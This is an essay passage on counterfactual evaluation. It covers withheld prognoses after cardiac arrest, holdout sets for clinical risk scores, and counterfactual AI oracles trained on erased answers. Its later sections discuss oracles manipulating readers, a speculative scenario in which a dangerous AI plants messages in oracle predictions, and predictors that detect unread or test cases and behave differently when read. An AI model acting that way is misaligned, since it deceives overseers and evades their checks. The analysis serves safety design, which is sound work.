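The 64 percent doesn't mean that most of these patients would have lived. If each of the 913 had a 1 percent chance of recovering, about nine would have done so. But the experts' estimates may be too low. They knew that the patients had died, and they had learned what to expect partly from hospitals where patients like these die after doctors withdraw support. Experts who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than those from elsewhere.

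The timing of the withdrawals is also worrying, because half of those for neurological reasons came within 76 hours of the arrest. The patients who regained consciousness took a median of 47 hours, but a quarter of them took more than 91. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* studied people who were still in a coma after 72 hours and found that 74 percent of those who later woke up had good neurological function at six months.

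Opinions about what would have happened are a weak substitute for outcomes, so other researchers have followed patients who stayed on life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after the arrest and did not have life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome, meaning moderate disability at worst.

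Single warning signs were unreliable in these patients, especially early on. Among the patients tested who went on to do well, doctors found no pupil or corneal reflexes in 5 of 29 in the first week, but in only 1 in 33 when they used each patient's latest test within two weeks. A combination of signs was much more reliable, as no patient with two or more unfavourable markers within 14 days had a good outcome.

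That result is reassuring, but it comes from at most 33 people who recovered. Even if doctors had tested all 33 fully, a rule that wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 9 percent of such patients would make no mistakes among 33 of them about one time in twenty. The study also left out 39 patients whose doctors withdrew support within four weeks. Their test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, and Goetze and colleagues reason that few of them would likely have recovered. This is plausible, but it assumes that the pattern seen in patients who stayed on support also holds for those who didn't. Doctors also knew the test results of the 101 patients and could still withdraw support after the fourth week, so the tests may have contributed to some of the later deaths.

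A smaller piece of evidence supports the same conclusion. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* mentions patients who stayed on life support despite poor findings. The researchers followed them long term and found no unexpected late recoveries.

The ideal evidence would come from places where doctors hardly ever withdraw life support, because every kind of patient would stay on it. Elmer and colleagues note that some researchers have worked in regions where law or culture rules out withdrawal. But doctors there may still treat a patient less intensively if they expect treatment to fail, so even this evidence may not show what full treatment could have achieved.

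Doctors probably miss few recoveries among patients with several bad markers measured over a week or more. They seem more likely to miss recoveries among patients they judge by a single bad sign or an early test, or while the prognosis is still unclear. The missing case sometimes occurs among these patients, so researchers could learn more by collecting it. It may hardly ever occur among patients with the worst results.

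### When the hardest questions are never hidden

The designers of a counterfactual oracle could have the same trouble even if their code gives every answer some chance of erasure. Suppose an engineer asks whether a dam will fail tonight, and the answer is randomly selected for erasure. She has to go without an answer, because asking again would defeat the purpose of erasure. Few organisations would accept that, so they would probably add a way to override erasure in an emergency. The probability of erasure in an emergency would then be zero, whatever the overall rate in the code.

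The oracle earns reward only for hidden answers. If it can tell from the question that nobody will hide the answer, every answer has an expected reward of zero, so it has no incentive to manipulate people or to be accurate. The quantity it should report, 𝔼(F | E), is also undefined if the answer is never hidden. A trained network would presumably still answer as it had learned to answer similar questions, much as the analyst extends a curve to patients with higher scores.

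Any erasure probability above zero gives the oracle the right incentive, but a system that learns only from hidden cases also needs a fair number of them.

Imagine an oracle that gets 10,000 questions a year, 20 of them about whether a particular bank will fail. The table shows how many of its answers the designers would hide at different rates.

| Erasure probability | Hidden answers per year | Hidden answers about banks per year | Chance of no hidden answer about banks in ten years | Years to collect 30 hidden answers about banks |
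|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 2 | Almost zero | 15 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 13% | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 | 82% | 1,500 |

Even 30 hidden answers would not be many. If one bank in twenty fails, they would include one or two failures.

The designers could hide answers to routine questions often and answers to urgent ones rarely. As long as they record the rate for each question and no rate is zero, they can weight each hidden case by one divided by its rate, as statisticians do with patients who had a small chance of going untreated. But an urgent question hidden at a rate of one in a thousand would count as a thousand questions, so the estimate would depend heavily on the one or two that happened to be hidden.

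For some questions, designers can create a comparison without hiding the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle. People read its answers, but it can only choose from a list that its designers consider safe. If the question is which research project will do best, they suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. This provides some evidence about projects the oracle didn't recommend, but it also means funding some bad ones. Xie and colleagues mention simulators as another source of information about actions nobody took. A simulator costs less than an experiment, but it can only cover what its designers already know how to model.

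### How large should a holdout set be?

A larger holdout set leaves more patients without a score but makes the next score more accurate. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express this trade-off in one formula. Let N be the number of patients between one update and the next, and n the number in the holdout set. The total cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n held-out patients. The cost can be the number of people who fall ill, or it can include the expense and side effects of treatment.

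Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 patients between updates. On average, 27 percent fall ill if clinicians have no score and 20 percent if they have a perfect one. Suppose also that the risk with a score trained on n patients is 7/n higher than with a perfect score, so k₂(n) = 0.20 + 7/n. A score trained on 100 patients is then no better than no score.

| Patients in the holdout set | Risk for patients with a score | Patients who fall ill, out of 10,000 |
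|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.0% | 2,700 |
| 500 | 21.4% | 2,168 |
| 1,000 | 20.7% | 2,133 |
| 2,000 | 20.35% | 2,168 |
| 4,000 | 20.2% | 2,290 |

The best size for the held-out set is 1,000 patients. This leads to 133 more illnesses than if everyone had a perfectly accurate score: 70 among the held-out patients because they have no score, and 63 among the others because their scores are slightly inaccurate. A smaller set would lead to more illnesses from inaccurate scores, and a larger one would lead to more from missing scores.

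The best size for the held-out group grows only with the square root of the number of patients. If it is 1,000 for 10,000 patients, it would be 10,000 for a million, so the share held out would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. A national health service can therefore hold out a much smaller share of its patients than a single hospital can.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the held-out group has a best size if more training data always makes the score more useful, with diminishing returns, and if a good enough score improves on usual care and a poor enough one worsens it. They also assume that the care of held-out patients doesn't depend on the size of the group, which might fail if clinicians apply lessons from the score to patients without one. Under these conditions, the best size is always larger than the minimum needed for the score to match usual care.

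### Holdout sets compared with the alternatives

The formula gives the best size for a holdout set but doesn't show that a hospital should have one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues address this with three theorems about bad outcomes over time. They count only the bad outcomes beyond those that would occur if clinicians knew everyone's usual-care risk exactly.

The theorems assume that this risk changes over time, but gradually, as does the mix of patients, and that patients arrive at a steady rate. They also assume that a score's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of patients in its training data, that the excess loss is proportional to that error, and that a perfect score would lead to fewer bad outcomes than usual care.

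With holdout sets, the number of excess illnesses can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. At that rate, a health service with eight times as many patients has only four times as many excess illnesses, or half as many per patient. To achieve this, the service has to update the score twice as often and double the size of each holdout set.

Without a holdout set, the number of excess illnesses grows at least in proportion to the number of patients, so eight times as many patients means at least about eight times as many excess illnesses. This is true whether a hospital never updates its score or retrains it on everybody. The old score becomes less accurate as the world changes, and plain retraining estimates the wrong quantity, so more data doesn't fix either problem.

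If the hospital can't update the score more often, the excess also grows in proportion to N with a holdout set, because each score goes out of date before the next one arrives. But as N increases, the cost of the holdout approach approaches that of an ideal procedure that gets the same kind of training data without withholding anyone's score. The other approaches cost more than this ideal, however many patients there are.

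The link between error and harm is the least realistic of the assumptions. If clinicians treat everyone with a score above 25 percent, it makes no difference whether a patient's score is 27 or 35, but an error that lowers it from 26 to 24 means she isn't treated. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that the result for hospitals without a holdout set still holds when the relation between error and harm is looser.

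The more serious limitation is that the theorems compare holdout sets only with alternatives whose predictions stay somewhat biased no matter how much data they use. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that in practice this includes every method without a holdout set, because hospitals can't record everything a score led clinicians to do. They accept that another method might be better with more detailed records or without drift. A hospital with complete notes and some untreated patients of every kind might do better by weighting its records, and one whose patients never change should keep its old score.

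### The figures for pre-eclampsia

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the formula to ASPRE, the pre-eclampsia score, in a region of 5 million people. The region has about 80,000 pregnancies a year and updates the score every five years, so N is 400,000. They assume that doctors give aspirin to the 10 percent of women with the highest estimated risk. The original patient data are not public, so they simulate a similar group of women from published figures.

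Their best estimate is a holdout set of 12,684 women (90 percent confidence interval 10,811 to 14,556), about 3 percent of the pregnancies. An earlier calculation by Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025), in *ASPRE example*, a guide to their software, gives 10,271. A method that assumes less about how accuracy improves with more data gives 13,313.

A health service that isn't sure of the best holdout size loses little by choosing a round number near it. On the curve fitted in the software guide, holding out 5,000 or 20,000 women instead of 10,271 would add fewer than 20 cases over five years to a total of about 8,200.

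With 12,684 women held out, the risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.35 percent for those women and 2.03 percent for the rest, a difference of about 41 extra cases in the holdout set. The region would have about 8,180 cases in five years, compared with about 9,420 if no woman had a score.

The published arithmetic has some inconsistencies. The paper gives k₁ as both 0.0235 and 0.02, though its results clearly use 0.0235. It also states that aspirin lowers a woman's risk to 63 percent of what it was, but the formula lowers it to 37 percent. The software guide agrees with the formula, describing a 63 percent reduction. If the paper's wording were right, the risk in the holdout set would be about 2.5 percent. The best size for the holdout set would also change, because the value of a more accurate score depends on how well aspirin works.

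The formula also minimises the total number of cases, but this doesn't guarantee enough information about every kind of woman. A combination of characteristics found in one pregnancy in 10,000 would turn up about once in the holdout set. The score for women with that combination would depend almost entirely on what the model had learned from other women.

### Is it ethical to withhold a score?

The 41 extra cases would happen to women whose doctors could have calculated a score and didn't. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that this looks ethically doubtful, but argue that having no holdout set can be worse, because a holdout set limits the harm to the people in it, while an inaccurate score harms people throughout the population. Everyone also faces the same random draw. Before it takes place, an average woman has a 2.04 percent risk of pre-eclampsia, compared with 2.35 percent in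 a region with no score.

But a doctor has a duty to the patient in front of her, who may not care about the average. Chislett and colleagues examine holdout sets against principles such as beneficence, autonomy and justice, and discuss consent and equipoise. Equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty about which of two options is better for a patient, is the usual justification for assigning patients at random in a trial. Equipoise is hard to claim for a holdout set, because the hospital introduced the score believing that it helps. The cost formula also assumes that the score helps, since a score that didn't help would not be worth updating.

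This objection gets weaker as the score ages. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend choosing the held-out women late in the five-year period, so that their data are recent when the new score comes into use. By then the old score is also at its least accurate, so a woman loses less by going without it, and may lose nothing if the score has drifted badly enough.

The stakes also vary with the illness. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that a holdout set is easier to justify for a condition like tooth decay, which isn't life-threatening and which dentists can usually identify without a score. At the other extreme, a hospital may consider it unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. In the formula, k₁ is then infinite and the best holdout set is empty. No patient goes without a score for the sake of later patients, but everyone relies on a score that gradually gets worse.

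Cardiac arrest is close to this extreme. Goetze and colleagues explain that they could not keep the test results from doctors or families because the tests were part of routine care. Hiding a prognosis would also not be enough if doctors withdrew life support for other reasons. To observe the missing outcome, doctors would have to continue life support for patients they believed had no chance, perhaps against the family's wishes. Some of those patients would survive in a condition they would not have wanted. Of the 101 patients in the German study, 25 were alive after a year but dependent on others for daily care.

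A waiting period is a milder way to create some of the missing cases. The hospital in the study of late recordings observed most patients for at least seven days before deciding whether to withdraw treatment. Waiting gives doctors a chance to see slow recoveries without assigning anyone to treatment at random, but they still can't see recoveries that would have taken longer than the wait.

The pre-eclampsia figures describe a plan and are based on simulated women. Some of the same researchers have updated a real score, which predicts emergency admissions in Scotland. Nobody had planned for safe updating when that score came into use, so they had to use the higher of the old and refitted scores. The time to arrange a holdout set is before the first score goes into use, when the score's benefits are least certain and withholding it is easiest to justify.

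For an oracle, k₁ is the loss from leaving a question unanswered. That loss is small if the question is about next year's profits, but could be enormous if it is about whether a new virus will spread. An answer that manipulates its readers could also do the most damage when the stakes are high, so designers have the most reason to hide answers to the questions people most need answered.

### Questions that come up only once

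A hospital can use what it learns from held-out patients because similar patients keep arriving. But many of the questions people most want to ask an AI are about a single event, such as whether a particular peace treaty will hold. The designers can grade the AI's answer if they hide it, but then nobody benefits from it, and once people read it, nobody can find out what would have happened if it had stayed hidden.

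Random erasure is still useful even if every question is unique. If the designers hide a random tenth of all answers, the average error on those answers is a fair estimate of what the average error on all answers would have been if none had been read.

But an oracle can have a good average and still give terrible answers to the questions that matter most. Suppose 10 of 10,000 questions are about possible catastrophes, and the designers hide one answer in a hundred. There is a 90 percent chance that none of the hidden answers is about a catastrophe. In that case, the oracle could be wrong about all ten and still have a perfect record on the hidden questions.

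To trust an answer about a single event, people must assume that the hidden questions were about events that resemble it in whatever determines the outcome. They must also assume that those features relate to the outcome in the same way in the new case, and that the oracle applies what it learned from the hidden questions when it answers the new one.

Clinicians make similar assumptions, since no two patients are identical. A model for pre-eclampsia treats a woman's risk as close to that of women with slightly different measurements. This is reasonable because the women share the same biology, and researchers can test the assumption on thousands of pregnancies. It is much less clear which cases are similar to a bank in trouble. A regulator could compare it with other banks of its size, banks that grew equally fast or banks in the last financial crisis, and each comparison might give a different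 chance of failure. Erasing more answers would make each estimate more precise, but she still wouldn't know which comparison to use.

Sudden change makes this worse. The theorems about holdout sets assume that risks change gradually. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a financial risk score that is fitted just before an unexpected disaster and may be useless afterwards. They point out that a new holdout set could then reset the score. But a regulator who asks whether a disaster is about to happen needs the answer beforehand, when all the withheld cases come from years without one.

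## What influence remains when a single output is hidden?

Even if a hospital hides the scores of randomly chosen patients, and includes enough patients of every kind, their doctors will still have been reading scores for everyone else. A clinician who has spent a year treating every patient in a certain group because they all had high scores has learned something about that group, and she will probably remember it when a score is missing.

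In the running example, clinicians who have never seen the score treat 80 percent of the frail patients and 20 percent of the robust ones, and 27 percent of the group fall ill. Suppose that after a year of using the score, they treat 90 percent of the frail and 60 percent of the robust patients whose scores are withheld. Then 33 percent of these frail patients and 14 percent of the robust ones fall ill, or 23.5 percent overall. A score refitted to these patients falls below the cut-off of 25, so clinicians stop treating everyone, which is the mistake the holdout set was meant to prevent.

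This is interference, in which one patient's score affects another patient's outcome. The notation so far has given each patient one outcome with a score and one without. With interference, the outcome also depends on the share of other patients who have scores. Y(0, 0.9) is the outcome of a patient without a score when 90 percent of the others have one, and Y(0, 0) is that patient's outcome when nobody has one. The hospital wants P(Y(0, 0) = 1 | X), which is 27 percent, but its holdout set estimates P(Y(0, 0.9) = 1 | X), which is 23.5 percent. Choosing the held-out patients at random doesn't help, because usual care has changed for the whole group they are drawn from.

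### How much do clinicians carry over?

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial at nine cancer clinics in the United States. An algorithm flagged patients with at least a 10 percent risk of dying within six months, and clinicians received reminders to talk with them about their illness and priorities. The share of visits with a documented conversation rose from 3.4 to 13.5 percent for flagged patients and from 0.9 to 3.0 percent for unflagged patients. After adjustment for clinic and time, the odds of a conversation roughly doubled for unflagged patients. But clinicians also got weekly emails comparing their conversation rates for all patients with those of their colleagues, so the flags may not explain much of the increase among unflagged patients.

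Another trial looked for carry-over and found none. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) randomised 5,060 hospital patients with sudden kidney damage. For half of them, an alert told clinicians that the patient was taking a drug that might make the damage worse. Clinicians stopped such a drug within a day for 61.1 percent of patients with an alert and 55.9 percent of those without. If clinicians had also been applying what they learned from the alerts to patients without them, this gap should have narrowed over time. It didn't narrow detectably with how long the alerts had been running (p = 0.51) or how many a clinician had seen (p = 0.48). However, both tests could have missed carry-over if clinicians learned everything from their first few alerts.

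Carry-over is hard to detect even in a well-run experiment. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, studied 1,891 first court appearances in Wisconsin. The judge saw a risk score for the arrested person only if the case number was even. The score made almost no difference, as the judge released 705 people without cash bail in each half. Imai and colleagues also found no sign that decisions depended on how many scores the judge had seen at the previous day's hearings (p = 0.71). But they warn that this test could reliably detect only a large effect, one that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7.

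Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a bigger sample wouldn't have fixed this test. The judge saw scores in about half of all cases, so any habit that depended on that share would have been the same throughout the experiment. Cases with and without scores could look alike because the score is useless, because the judge learned from it and applied the lesson to everyone, or because she ignored a score she saw only half the time.

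Raji and Liu mostly model the last of these. In their models the judge decides unscored cases as she always has, but how readily she follows a score depends on how often she sees one. Suppose clinicians in the running example would treat half of their patients without the score, and treat every patient for whom they follow it. They follow it 60 percent of the time if half of their patients have a score, and 80 percent of the time if all do. A trial that hides half of the scores would find that the score raises the share of patients treated by 30 percentage points, but full use would raise it by 40. Hiding half of the scores can also make the score look more useful than it will be, if clinicians have limited time and ignore a larger share of warnings when they see more of them.

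Few trials measure contamination, which occurs when people in the control group get the treatment being tested. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* (Magill, Knight and colleagues, 2019) covered 234 mental health trials that mentioned it. Only 23 reported the share of the control group affected, and the median was 13 percent. The review also cites eight trials of clinical guidelines, where the median was 24 percent and the range was zero to 65 percent. These figures are for treatments and advice rather than risk scores, and researchers who measure contamination may be those who expect it.

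### Withholding the score from whole clinics

A doctor who learns from an alert that a prescription is unwise may avoid it for control patients too, so a hospital can randomise clinicians instead of patients. *A pragmatic parallel arm randomized-controlled trial*, about antipsychotic prescriptions for older people, does this for that reason. Doctors also learn from colleagues, so some trials randomise whole clinics. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges*, a current trial, assigns 181 primary care practices to either show flags for overdose risk or not.

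This takes many more patients. People at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient from a clinic adds less information than one from somewhere new. Magill and colleagues give the standard formula for how much larger the sample must be:

D = 1 + I(k − 1)

Here k is the number of patients per clinic, and I, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike patients at the same clinic are. With 100 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.05, D is 5.95. The hospital system whose best holdout size was 1,000 patients would need to hold out about 5,950 to learn as much about the average risk. Held-out patients would then have about 420 extra illnesses from going without a score, instead of 70. A rational system would accept less accuracy rather than hold out that many patients, but it would still face a worse trade-off than before.

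In *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, Hemming and Taljaard (2023) advise researchers to randomise whole clusters only when they must. They worry mainly that staff who know their clinic's assigned group may recruit different kinds of patients, which can bias the result in either direction. Contamination biases a trial more predictably, by making the treatment look weaker. A holdout set that includes every eligible patient from routine records should mostly avoid the recruitment problem.

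Some trialists prefer to accept contamination and enlarge the trial. Wilson and colleagues cite simulations in which this gave more statistical power than randomising clusters. But *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* warns that a larger sample alone can't solve the problem, because the estimate stays biased. Both can be right, because a bigger trial can still show that a diluted effect exists, which may be all that a trial of an alert needs to show. But a holdout set is needed to estimate the risk itself, and with ten times as many patients the hospital would get a more precise estimate that was still biased, at 23.5.

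A score can also keep influencing a clinic after it is withdrawn, because the staff who learned from it still work there. The cleanest comparison is with clinics that have never had the score, but then the same communities go without it every time, and we can no longer argue that everyone faces the same random draw.

Another approach is to measure the carry-over and correct for it. *Protocol for the Effectiveness of an Anesthesiology Control Tower System* expects clinicians to learn from a monitoring service and apply what they learn to control patients, so it plans to compare those patients with similar ones from before the trial. Wilson and colleagues planned a similar comparison, but the pandemic made it unreliable. Serious outcomes occurred in 16.8 percent of the earlier patients and 26.8 percent of the trial's control group, because the later patients were sicker. Old records are least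 reliable for checking holdout sets when conditions are changing, which is also when holdout sets are most useful.

Blinding clinicians is hard because they can see when a score is missing. If the software shows alerts only for high-risk patients, a held-out patient looks the same as a low-risk one, so clinicians don't know who is held out. But they may take the missing alert as a sign of low risk. *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice*, a trial protocol, rejects randomising patients partly for this reason: a doctor who saw an alert for one patient might assume that the next patient, who has no alert, doesn't have the problem. Suppose this mistake leads clinicians to treat only 60 percent of the frail held-out patients and 10 percent of the robust ones. The risk would be 30.5 percent, so the refitted score would be too high, and the held-out patients would have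 got worse care than they would have without the software.

### Two oracles, one question

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of the same problem with oracles. If the first oracle's answer is erased, nobody should ask a second oracle the same question. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second oracles' answers are erased, and let F be the result they predict. The first oracle earns reward only when E₁ occurs, so its best answer is 𝔼(F | E₁). The person asking wants 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected result when nobody reads either answer.

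Suppose each oracle's answer stays hidden 10 percent of the time, independently of the other. Both are hidden in 1 percent of cases. So in 90 percent of the cases from which the first oracle learns, people are still reading the second:

𝔼(F | E₁) = 0.9 × 𝔼(F | E₁, second answer read) + 0.1 × 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂)

The company earns 6 if nobody reads a forecast, and 4.2 plus 60 percent of the forecast if people do. Investors ask the second oracle only when the first one's answer is erased. The second oracle is therefore graded only when both answers are hidden, so it forecasts 6. When investors read that forecast, the company earns 7.8. The first oracle's best forecast is then 0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × 6, or 7.62. With a third oracle in reserve it would be about 8.66, and with an endless supply it would approach 10.5, the self-consistent forecast that the erasures were supposed to prevent.

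A rule against asking twice doesn't help if two firms each run an oracle and both publish their forecasts. Suppose the company's profit responds to the average of whatever forecasts are public. Each oracle learns from cases in which its own forecast was hidden but the other's was usually public. The table shows where both forecasts settle.

| How often each oracle's answer is hidden | Share of its training cases in which people read the other oracle | Forecast with separate draws | Forecast with one shared draw |
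|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 7.3 | 6 |
| 10% | 90% | 9.5 | 6 |
| 1% | 99% | 10.4 | 6 |

A single oracle's best answer is the same however rarely the designers hide it. With two oracles, hiding answers less often moves both forecasts further from 6.

Neither oracle gains anything by manipulating readers with its own answer, because it is scored only when nobody reads that answer. But the choice between self-consistent forecasts is again arbitrary. In the earlier example, a founder's startup has a 40 percent chance of success if no oracle answers, but announcing either 10 or 90 percent would make that forecast come true. If a rival oracle says 10 percent, the first oracle's best answer is 13 percent (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40). If the rival says 90 percent, the best answer is 85 percent. Each oracle would be accurately forecasting the effects of the other's answer.

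### Why a shared draw needs agreement

Using one random draw for both oracles fixes this, because their answers are then always hidden together. E₁ and E₂ become the same event, and both oracles forecast 6. This is equivalent to randomising whole clinics, which also withholds predictions at the level where their influence spreads.

Two firms have to cooperate to do this. They need a common source of random numbers, and they have to agree which questions belong together. For example, a forecast of a company's profit affects its share price, and a forecast for its main supplier affects both. After an erasure, nobody can publish anything relevant until the outcome is known, which could take a year for a forecast of annual profits. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a new oracle to start as soon as the last one has shut down, but after an erasure the last one doesn't shut down until the grading is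 finished.

Every operator would also have a reason to cheat. A firm that issued a forecast when all the others withheld theirs would have the only one on the market, and customers would pay a lot for it. If the firm sold it privately, the others might not find out and would keep training on cases they believed were clean.

Operators who can't share a draw could tell each other afterwards which answers they had hidden, and train only on cases where all of them had hidden the answer. If each oracle is hidden 10 percent of the time, that leaves 1 percent of cases with two oracles and 0.1 percent with three, which would be too few to learn from for most kinds of question.

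Other AI systems might affect the hidden case without anyone asking them a question. In online discussions of the design, critics have imagined an oracle that predicts a long text, such as an article that will appear next year. If a dangerous AI arises in the world where the answer stays hidden, it could plant a message in that article. The oracle would include the message in its prediction, and people would read it in the world where the answer is revealed. If the periods covered by different oracles overlap, a message from decades in the future could pass back from one oracle to the next.

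Defenders replied that the dangerous AI would have to give something up in its own world to gain influence in one that, from its point of view, never happened, and not every AI would reason that way. They also suggested that whenever an answer is erased, people should stop using oracles until the period it covered is over. One critic accepted that this would break the chain, but a message could still travel back one step. All of this is very speculative, and a one-number forecast leaves little room for a message, but the possibility gives some reason to prefer short forecasts about the near future.

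### No answer today, or no predictor ever?

Even a perfectly coordinated erasure removes only the current answers. Earlier answers have already changed what people believe, which firms survived and how institutions work, and they are also part of X, the information the oracle uses to make its next forecast. If s₁ to sₜ record whether people read each answer so far, hiding today's answer sets only sₜ to zero, whereas in a world without the predictor all of them would be zero.

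The banking regulator's inspectors used to notice trouble nine times out of ten, which kept the bank's chance of failing at 5 percent instead of 50. Suppose she has relied on an oracle for ten years and let half of her inspectors go, and the rest now notice trouble only half the time. If today's answer is hidden, the bank's chance of failing is 25 percent. That correctly answers the question the oracle is asked, but it would be a poor guide to how banks would have fared without oracles. Comparing failure rates with hidden and public answers would also overstate the oracle's value, since her inspectors used to prevent some of the failures it now prevents.

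Something similar may have happened in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopy. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without the AI. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the mix of patients may have changed.

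*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before they had the AI and 27.2 percent after they lost it. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.76 to 1.12, excludes a fall as large as the Polish one (0.69), although the studies counted different growths. Losing a tool altogether may also affect doctors differently from working without it now and then. A held-out patient's doctor is only working without it now and then, so the Polish study is closer to her case, but it is also the weaker study.

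So earlier predictions can still affect a case whose score is hidden. Hiding the score does less harm if clinicians have learned from past scores, and more if they have come to rely on them. Starting the holdout set when the score is first introduced would give the hospital at least one measurement from before clinicians had much time to do either.

For some decisions, the altered world is the relevant one. A regulator deciding whether to switch her oracle off tomorrow should use the 25 percent figure, because she can't get her old inspectors back by then. To judge whether buying the oracle was wise, she needs the 5 percent figure.

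### What counts as a hidden answer?

The consistency assumption requires "nobody reads the answer" to describe one specific situation, but the phrase can describe several, and these lead to very different risks for the regulator's bank.

| What happens when the first oracle's answer is hidden | Chance that the regulator steps in | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staff keep watch as they did before there was an oracle | 90% | 5% |
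| Staff keep watch, but there are fewer of them after years of relying on the oracle | 50% | 25% |
| The regulator notices the missing answer and orders a full inspection | 100% | 0% |
| She asks a second oracle, reads "5 percent" and moves her staff elsewhere | 0% | 50% |

An oracle trained on cases where its answer was hidden will forecast an average over the situations that actually occurred in those cases. Suppose a regulator orders an inspection every time an answer is hidden, and the inspections prevent every failure. The oracle will learn that troubled banks never fail. On an ordinary day, it will then show her a 0 percent risk of failure even though she has ordered no inspection.

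Clinical researchers face the same problem with patients who might change their habits if they knew that no treatment existed. Hemming and Taljaard mention "disappointment" effects among trial participants who learn that they are in the control group, for instance in a study of cash payments. Others get the treatment elsewhere. In a breast cancer screening trial that Magill and colleagues cite, 22 percent of the control group had a mammogram outside the trial. A pregnant woman in a holdout set, or her doctor, might likewise find a way to calculate the missing score.

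One can always define the hidden case as whatever happens under the operator's procedure for erasing answers. The equations then hold, but to understand the forecast, readers need to know the procedure, including whether the person who asked hears about the erasure and whether she may ask someone else.

Some participants in the online discussions suggested telling the oracle to assume that all its future answers will be erased too, so that asking again would do no harm. The reply was that such a run of erasures is extremely unlikely and would leave the person asking very frustrated, so the oracle would be forecasting how people behave when their oracle seems to have broken.

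It would be better if nobody noticed when an answer was hidden. Software could put thousands of routine questions to the oracle and release most of the answers, so that no one is waiting for any particular one. That might work for questions about company profits, but not for a regulator who is worried about one bank, because she would notice that the answer to her question was missing.

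## Will an AI trained on unread answers behave the same when it is read?

If an oracle's designers hide enough answers to every kind of question, no other oracle supplies the missing answers, and nobody notices which ones are missing, then the training data will not reflect the oracle's influence. Data like these would be enough to fix a hospital's risk score. A risk equation multiplies a patient's measurements by fixed coefficients, so she gets the same score whether or not her doctor will see it. Influence can bias the data that statisticians use to estimate those coefficients, but better data remove that bias.

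A capable AI might also choose an answer partly for its effect on the people who read it, which a risk equation can't do. Training on unread answers doesn't rule this out, because it determines only which answers score well. A system could arrive at those answers in several ways, some of which would lead it to answer differently once people are reading.

### Two predictors with the same record

Rubi and Johannes make this argument about an oracle trained on historical records, where its answers had no effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke's invented companies can illustrate it. A company with a public forecast earns 70 percent of the profit it would have earned if no one had read the forecast, plus 60 percent of the forecast.

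Imagine two predictors trained on company profits recorded before either predictor existed. The unread-world predictor reports what a company would earn if nobody read the forecast. The real-world predictor reports what the company will earn, including any effect of the forecast. The old records contain no forecasts, so both predictors give the same correct answers on them.

| Unread profit | Both predictors on old records | Unread-world predictor, once people read it | Real-world predictor, once people read it |
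|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Forecasts 6, company earns 7.8 | Forecasts 10.5, company earns 10.5 |
| 10 | 10 | Forecasts 10, company earns 13 | Forecasts 17.5, company earns 17.5 |
| 20 | 20 | Forecasts 20, company earns 26 | Forecasts 35, company earns 35 |

More old records wouldn't help to tell the two apart, because neither predictor makes any errors on them.

Rubi and Johannes note that random erasure can give a different result from historical data. The oracle answers before the draw, when people will probably read its answer. If the designers hide one answer in ten, the real-world predictor should forecast about 9.5 for the company with an unread profit of 6, because that is the average result it can expect. When that answer stays hidden, the company earns 6 and the squared error is about 12. Training on such cases would push the forecast down towards 6.

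This works only if the oracle can't predict which answers will stay hidden. If a real-world predictor could, it would forecast 6 in the hidden cases and 10.5 in the others. Its record on the hidden cases would be perfect, but it would still account for its own influence whenever people were reading. Designers can make the draw unpredictable, but other clues may remain. For example, operators might never hide answers to urgent questions, or the questions in an early training phase might look different from live ones.

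Current language models can pick up clues of this kind. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use, and the models' scores ranked a random test transcript above a random real one 76 to 89 percent of the time. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the models act on what they recognise.

Drug trials have a similar weakness. Trialists don't tell patients whether they have the drug or a placebo, because knowing could change how they behave, but side effects sometimes reveal it. In an erasure scheme, the designers have to keep the predictor from knowing whether its answer will be read, and fairly good blinding may not be enough. A system that changed its behaviour only when it was almost certain that people would read its answer would still do well in nearly every case where the answer was hidden.

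### What else a perfect record leaves open

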